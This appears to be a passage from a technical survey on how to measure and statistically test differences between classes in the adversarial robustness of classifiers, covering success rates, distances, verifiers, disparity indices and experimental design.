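Adversarial attacks succeeded more often on attack traffic in every dataset, by 9 to 12 percentage points in four of them and by 26 in HIKARI-2021. Attack traffic was misclassified far more often in HIKARI-2021 than in NSL-KDD, even though the success rates across all traffic were about the same.

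The rate for normal traffic cannot be worked out by subtraction, because the five classes must have had unequal weights in the overall rate. The test had equal numbers of connections from NSL-KDD's four attack classes and one normal class, but the rates count only connections that a model first classified correctly. If the models had recognised all five classes equally well before the attack, the attack classes alone would have contributed 0.8 × 39%, or 31.2%, which is more than the overall 28.6%.

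The attack-only figures also overstate how much traffic would get through unnoticed. With several classes, an adversarial attack counts as successful even if the model only mistakes one kind of intrusion for another, which would still raise an alarm. A two-class detector would avoid this problem because any misclassified intrusion would be labelled normal. Li also did not check that the altered traffic would still cause harm.

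### Comparing directions when the permitted changes differ

Giving attackers the same budget in both directions can be as unrealistic as giving them the same budget for every feature. *Adversarial robustness with nonuniform perturbations* notes that uniform changes across features do not produce realistic attacks on malware or financial data. The changes an attacker can make also depend on the direction of the attack. A malware author may be free to add code but not to remove it, while someone trying to get a harmless program blocked may be able to do both, or may have no access to the program at all.

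Comparing one direction across several classifiers avoids this problem. If the permitted changes and test inputs stay the same, a rise in attack success from a detector trained at a 1:1 class ratio to one trained at 1:50 is meaningful even if nobody attacks the benign class. Experimenters could repeat the test on benign inputs, with separate limits on the permitted changes, and compare whether attack success rises or falls in each direction, but not by how much.

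Testing both directions on one classifier, with realistic limits on each attacker, shows an operator which attack is more likely to succeed. But a gap between the two might come entirely from the limits. Giving both attackers the same set of changes isolates the classifier's contribution, even if one of the attacks would never happen. That set has to include both additions and removals. On a monotonic detector, every attack on malware would fail if the test allowed only additions, and every attack on benign files would fail if it allowed only removals.

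Raw counts of changes are a poor way to compare attack directions, since adding seven words to a message is easier than removing seven that it needs. A certified radius for malware also cannot be compared with an attack success rate for benign files, because the radius is a guaranteed minimum and the success rate depends on how good the attack was. A common measure of effort, such as the money or working time each attacker must spend, would make the directions comparable even when the permitted changes have nothing in common.

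## How equality between classes is measured and tested

Two classes can look equally vulnerable on one measure and very different on another, even when the detector and the attack are the same. An experimenter has to choose a measure, such as a success rate, a distance or a guarantee, and then test whether chance alone could explain any difference.

### One budget or all of them

The detector trained at 1:50 in the two-curve example gives these results as the attacker's budget grows:

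| Budget | Minority attack success | Majority attack success | Class gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2% | 38 points |
| 2 | 81% | 16% | 64 points |
| 4 | 100% | 85% | 15 points |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Among inputs that the detector classifies correctly, the median change needed for a successful attack is 1.2 for the minority class and 3.0 for the majority. Success rates at a budget of 6 don't show this gap, because attacks in both directions succeed almost every time. The same was true of Han and Rubinstein's linear classifiers, where attacks always succeeded in both directions but 2s needed 1.6 times as much change as 1s.

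Robustness rankings can also depend on the attack budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared four robust training methods on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 1/255 per pixel, adversarial training had the lowest robust error of the four, at 38%. At 8/255 it had the highest, at 92%, and the method that had been third had the lowest, at 73%. They also found that 12 of the 22 robustness papers they checked from three leading conferences gave results for only one budget.

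Risse and colleagues recommend plotting robust error at every budget. They use the plot to compare classifiers, but it can also compare two classes on one classifier. For example, when the wide and narrow classes have equal counts, their curves cross at a budget of 0.75.

Such a plot also helps catch faulty attacks. Carlini and colleagues advise extending it to larger budgets until the attack succeeds on every input, and checking that the success rate never falls as the budget grows. If the curve for one class levels off at 60%, the attack has probably stalled on that class.

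### The smallest successful change

The success rate of an attack with no budget limit is uninformative, so Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance between an input and its successfully changed version. An attack that looks for the smallest change gives one such distance per input, and sorting these distances gives the whole curve of success rate against budget. For an attack with a fixed budget, such as PGD, the experimenter can search for the smallest budget that works on each input.

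If an attack fails on 5% of one class and 40% of the other, the mean distance over successful attacks leaves out the most robust inputs of the second class and makes that class look weaker than it is. The median avoids this problem if the attack succeeds on more than half of each class and the experimenter counts each failure as a distance beyond the attack's limit.

*Fairness Through Robustness* turns its plots of distance to the boundary into a single index. It takes the area under each class's curve, which equals the class's accuracy times the mean distance of its correctly classified inputs. With two classes, the index is

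area for this class / area for the other class − 1

In the two-curve example, at a ratio of 1:50, the areas are 1.10 for the minority and 2.98 for the majority. The index is −0.63 for the minority and +1.70 for the majority, so the same gap looks much larger when measured for the majority. Like robust accuracy, the index also mixes ordinary errors with closeness to the decision boundary.

The exact distance from an input to a deep network's decision boundary is hard to compute. An attack gives an upper bound, because a smaller change might also have worked, and a certificate gives a lower bound. The researchers tested both on logistic regression models, where they could calculate the distance exactly, using 151 groups of images defined by class, gender or ethnicity. Each of two attacks correctly identified whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 cases (83%). Certificates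 from randomised smoothing did so in 101 cases (67%), where guessing would be right about half the time. Part of the disagreement may arise because smoothing replaces the classifier with an averaged version, whose boundary can lie elsewhere.

On five deep networks, the two attacks found a gap in the same direction 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both attacks follow gradients and can err in the same way.

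### Tables of source and target class

When there are many classes, a table with one row per true class and one column per target class shows which misclassifications are easy to cause. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) contains an early example. The researchers tried to make a classifier mistake each of 10,000 MNIST test images for each of the nine other digits by setting up to 14.5% of the image's pixels to full brightness. About 97% of the 90,000 attempts succeeded, and the successful ones changed an average of 4% of the pixels, or 32 out of 784.

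Results varied widely around those averages, depending on the original digit and the target. Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, while images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Attacks with 1 as the target had the lowest success rates and the largest changes to the images.

To combine success and distortion, the researchers repeated the attack with nine distortion limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. For each pair of digits, they added up the average distortion over the range of success rates, much like finding the area under a curve, and called the result hardness. Hardness still separates pairs whose success rates are all near 100% at a high limit.

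The permitted changes may explain some of the asymmetry. Brightening pixels adds strokes, and because a 1 has so few, this can make a 1 look like another digit more easily than it can make another digit look like a 1. When the attack could only darken pixels, overall success dropped to 64.7%. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) has a similar table, also for an attack that chooses pixels by their influence on the output. In that table, the most vulnerable digits were 1, 9 and 6, and the easiest targets were 2, 8 and 3, so the two tables agree only in part.

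Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, call the two ways of reading such a table source-class fairness and target-class fairness. Source-class fairness concerns how hard it is to attack inputs from each class. They measure it by the average number of small attack steps needed to cause an error, or by the number of inputs in each class that survive a fixed attack. Target-class fairness concerns which classes the model mistakes attacked inputs for. They count how often attacked inputs receive each label and measure how far these counts are from equal.

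Their training method stops each training attack at the decision boundary, so that inputs from easily attacked classes are not pushed far past it, and discourages the network from favouring particular wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the worst class's robust error by about 10 points compared with ordinary adversarial training.

With two classes, the distinction between source and target mostly disappears, because a successful attack on one class always produces the other's label. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 minority inputs and 20 of 100 majority inputs, a source-class gap of 40 percentage points. Of the 80 successful attacks, the 60 on minority inputs are the same 60 that produce the majority label.

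Counting errors by target class can also mislead when the test set is unbalanced. Medi and colleagues use a Class False Positive Score, the share of all errors that end up in a given class. In the first example, a domain detector tested under attack on 500 domains of each class labelled 300 malicious domains as benign and 260 benign domains as malicious. The score for the benign class was 300/560, or 54%. With ten times as many benign domains in the test set, it would fall to 10%, although neither direction of attack would be harder.

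### Verified distances for each class

A verifier is a program that either proves that no change within a budget can alter the classifier's answer or finds a change that does. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues (2024) ran a verifier repeatedly on each image to find the largest budget at which the answer provably could not change, to within 0.002 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. This avoids the problem of stalled attacks, but each query could take up to an hour, and about 2% of cases ran out of time or memory. They therefore studied only three small networks trained on MNIST, and tested them on 100 training images and 100 test images per digit.

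The results confirm that rankings can change with the budget even when no attack is involved. At a budget of 0.012, two of the networks had robust accuracies of 94.8% and 93.9%. At 0.04, the first fell to 40.4% and the second to 71.9%.

To compare digits, Bosman and colleagues excluded misclassified images and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Each class has a curve showing the share of inputs whose distance to the nearest adversarial example is below each value, and the test measures the largest vertical gap between two classes' curves. For correctly classified inputs, that share is a perfect attacker's success rate, so the gap is the largest difference in attack success between the two classes at any one budget. In the two-curve example at 1:50, the largest gap is 65 percentage points, at a budget of about 2.1.

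They report that the distributions for different digits differed significantly, but in their appendix, 28 of the 135 comparisons between pairs of digits on test images, across the three networks, were not significant at the 5% level. Those 28 results do not establish equality, because with fewer than 100 images per digit the test can detect only gaps of about 20 points or more. Conversely, 135 tests at the 5% level would produce about seven significant results by chance if no digits differed.

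Which digits differed also depended on the network. The difference between 2s and 9s was significant in two networks (p = 0.013 and p < 0.001) but not in the third (p = 0.68). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the classes were really the same.

The researchers also took images of 9s and measured the distance to each of the other digits. The same images therefore appear in every distribution, but the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes independent samples. A test based on the difference in distances for each image would suit these data better.

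### Indices of the class gap

Shah and colleagues avoid both attacks and verifiers. For each input, they take the model's confidence in the true class minus its highest confidence in any other class, set negative values to zero, and multiply by a constant. The result is a lower bound on the Euclidean change that would alter the answer. They average it over each class and then calculate four indices. If the two classes of a two-class detector score a and b, with a the larger, the indices become:

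| Index | What it measures | Value for two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness Disparity Index | Best class minus worst class | a − b |
| Normalised Robustness Gini Coefficient | Inequality relative to the average | (a − b) / (2(a + b)) |
| Worst-Case Class Robustness | Score of the worst class | b |
| Fairness-Penalised GREAT Score | Average minus a penalty for the gap | (a + b)/2 − λ(a − b) |

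With the penalty λ set to 0.5, the last index equals b when there are only two classes. The four indices for a two-class detector therefore contain no more information than its two class scores.

The finding that more robust models tend to have larger class gaps, based on 22 models, depends on measuring the gap in absolute terms. Among the 17 CIFAR-10 models, the five with the lowest overall scores had the five smallest absolute gaps. But the five with the highest overall scores had the five lowest Gini coefficients, so the most robust models were the most equal by this relative measure.

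Neither pattern is reliable, because the score depends on how confident a model is. Two of the 17 models had similar accuracy under a standard set of attacks (73.7% and 72.9%), but the first had the smallest absolute gap, 0.11, and the second had the largest, 0.43. Their average scores were 0.105 and 0.488, so the first had much less room for a gap.

With 1,000 samples in each of ten classes, the researchers guarantee with 95% confidence that the sampling error in every class score is at most 0.069. The error in the gap could be twice that, about 0.14, which is more than the measured gap for three of the models. This kind of guarantee is conservative, so the true errors are probably smaller.

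### How many inputs a comparison needs

Suppose an experimenter attacks 150 correctly classified inputs from each class, and the attack succeeds on 30 majority inputs (20%) and 45 minority inputs (30%). The standard error of the difference, which is its typical error from the choice of inputs, is

√(0.2 × 0.8/150 + 0.3 × 0.7/150) = 0.050

The ten-point gap is two standard errors, just enough to be significant at the 5% level, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 19.7 points. If the true rates were 20% and 30%, a repeat experiment would show a significant gap only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 290 inputs per class, and detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 25% with the same reliability would require about 1,100.

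Showing that classes are equally vulnerable takes even more data. The experimenter first has to choose the largest gap that would be unimportant, perhaps five points, and then show that all plausible values of the true gap are smaller. With success rates near 25%, ruling out a five-point gap by the usual standard takes about 400 inputs per class, even if the observed gap is exactly zero. Classes tested with 150 inputs each can therefore show "no significant difference" and still differ by several points.

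### Choosing a test

The calculation above is a two-proportion test. It suits a comparison between two classes on one classifier at one budget, because the minority and majority classes contain different inputs. Fisher's exact test is safer when the counts are very small.

McNemar's test is the right test for comparing two classifiers on the same inputs. It uses only the inputs that fool one classifier but not the other. Suppose that, of 150 minority-class images, 30 fool a classifier trained on balanced data and 45 fool one trained on 20/80 data. If 28 images fool both, then 2 fool only the first classifier and 17 fool only the second. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. If only 10 images fooled both, the split would be 20 to 35, and the evidence would be about as weak as in the two-proportion test.

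Chernikova and Oprea used the same 62 domains against all five detectors, so McNemar's test suits their data. The test requires inputs that both classifiers labelled correctly before the attack, and this restriction can exaggerate the difference between them.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test applies when the experimenter has a distance for each input and no reason to prefer one budget. Because it uses the largest gap across all budgets, that gap must be larger to count as significant. With 150 inputs per class, the threshold is about 16 percentage points, compared with about 10 for a two-proportion test at a budget fixed in advance. An experimenter who tries many budgets and then applies the two-proportion test to the largest gap will find false differences too often. A significant Kolmogorov–Smirnov result can come from any difference in the curves' shape, so the experimenter has to check the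 curves to see which class is easier to attack.

### Thousands of results from a few models

Running seven attacks on 150 images gives 1,050 results per class, but an image near the boundary will probably fall to all seven. If the results for one image have a correlation of 0.8, the 1,050 results carry about as much information as

1,050 / (1 + 6 × 0.8) = 181

independent ones. A gap between 20% and 30% would look like more than five standard errors if the experimenter treated every result as independent, when it is really about 2.2. One remedy is to count an image as vulnerable if any attack succeeds on it, which gives one result per image. Carlini and colleagues recommend this way of counting for another reason as well. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of a class, the whole class is vulnerable, although each attack's success rate is only 50%.

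Alecci and colleagues ran nearly 13,000 tests but report a statistical test only for the effect of the image source. They compared distributions of success rates using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and rejected equality for cats and dogs (p = 0.01), although they describe the two curves for that task as almost overlapping. The success rates come from overlapping sets of models and images, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. They report no test for the difference between minority and majority classes. The contrast they describe for men and women seems too strong to be due to the choice of 150 images, but results from those images don't measure how much the contrast would vary if they retrained the networks.

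Testing how class ratio affects the class gap requires several training runs at each ratio, because the gap can also vary between runs at the same ratio. If the standard deviation between runs is 6 points, five runs at each of two ratios give a standard error of 3.8 points for the change in the gap, however many images the experimenter attacks. Alecci and colleagues had only one run for each combination of settings.

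### An experiment that separates the causes

The photographs of men and women could support a much more informative experiment. It would need these training sets:

| Training set | Men | Women | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,500 | 3,500 | Large balanced control |
| B | 875 | 3,500 | Men as the minority |
| C | 3,500 | 875 | Women as the minority |
| D | 875 | 875 | Balanced, with as few men as B |
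| E | 2,188 | 2,187 | Balanced, with the same total as B |
| F | 219 | 875 | The ratio in B with a quarter of the data |
| G | 875 | 219 | The ratio in C with a quarter of the data |

Going from set A to set B changes the ratio and removes photographs of men, as in the original study. Going from D to B adds only photographs of women, so if attacks on men become more successful, a shortage of photographs of men cannot be the reason. Going from F to B keeps the ratio and adds photographs of both classes. Set E controls for total size.

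Comparing B and C separates the effect of being the minority from any lasting difference between men and women. The gap is the attack success rate on men minus the rate on women. Half the difference between the two gaps (B minus C) estimates the effect of the ratio, and half their sum estimates the lasting difference. In the earlier example with a wide and a narrow class, the gap (wide minus narrow) was +11 points when the wide class was the minority and −25 when the narrow class was. The effect of the ratio is (11 + 25)/2 = 18 points, and the lasting difference is (11 − 25)/2 = −7 points, close to the −5 in the balanced control.

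Training five networks on each set would require 35 networks per network design, fewer than the 72 in the original study. Each run should use a different random subset of the photographs and different starting weights. Some runs should also start from scratch, because repeated runs from the same pretrained network would share its bias. *Fairness Through Robustness* found that networks first trained on other images carried over class differences that could persist after further training.

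The attack must be tuned separately for each class, but the perturbation budget must be the same for all classes. Alecci and colleagues recommend that attackers use class-specific perturbation strengths, which would give one class a larger budget than the other. The experimenter can instead adjust the step size, number of steps and number of random restarts for each class until further effort brings no more successes. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking this by doubling the number of steps. If doubling raises the success rate on women but not on men, the attack on women was incomplete.

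Attacking every test photograph that a network classifies correctly, instead of 150 per class, would cut the standard error of the gap between two classes' rates of 20% and 30% from 5 points to about 2. For each run, class and budget, experimenters should publish the number of inputs tested, the number classified correctly before the attack and the number still correct after it. Readers can calculate the attack success rate and robust accuracy from these counts. A file with the result for every image would also let them run paired tests.
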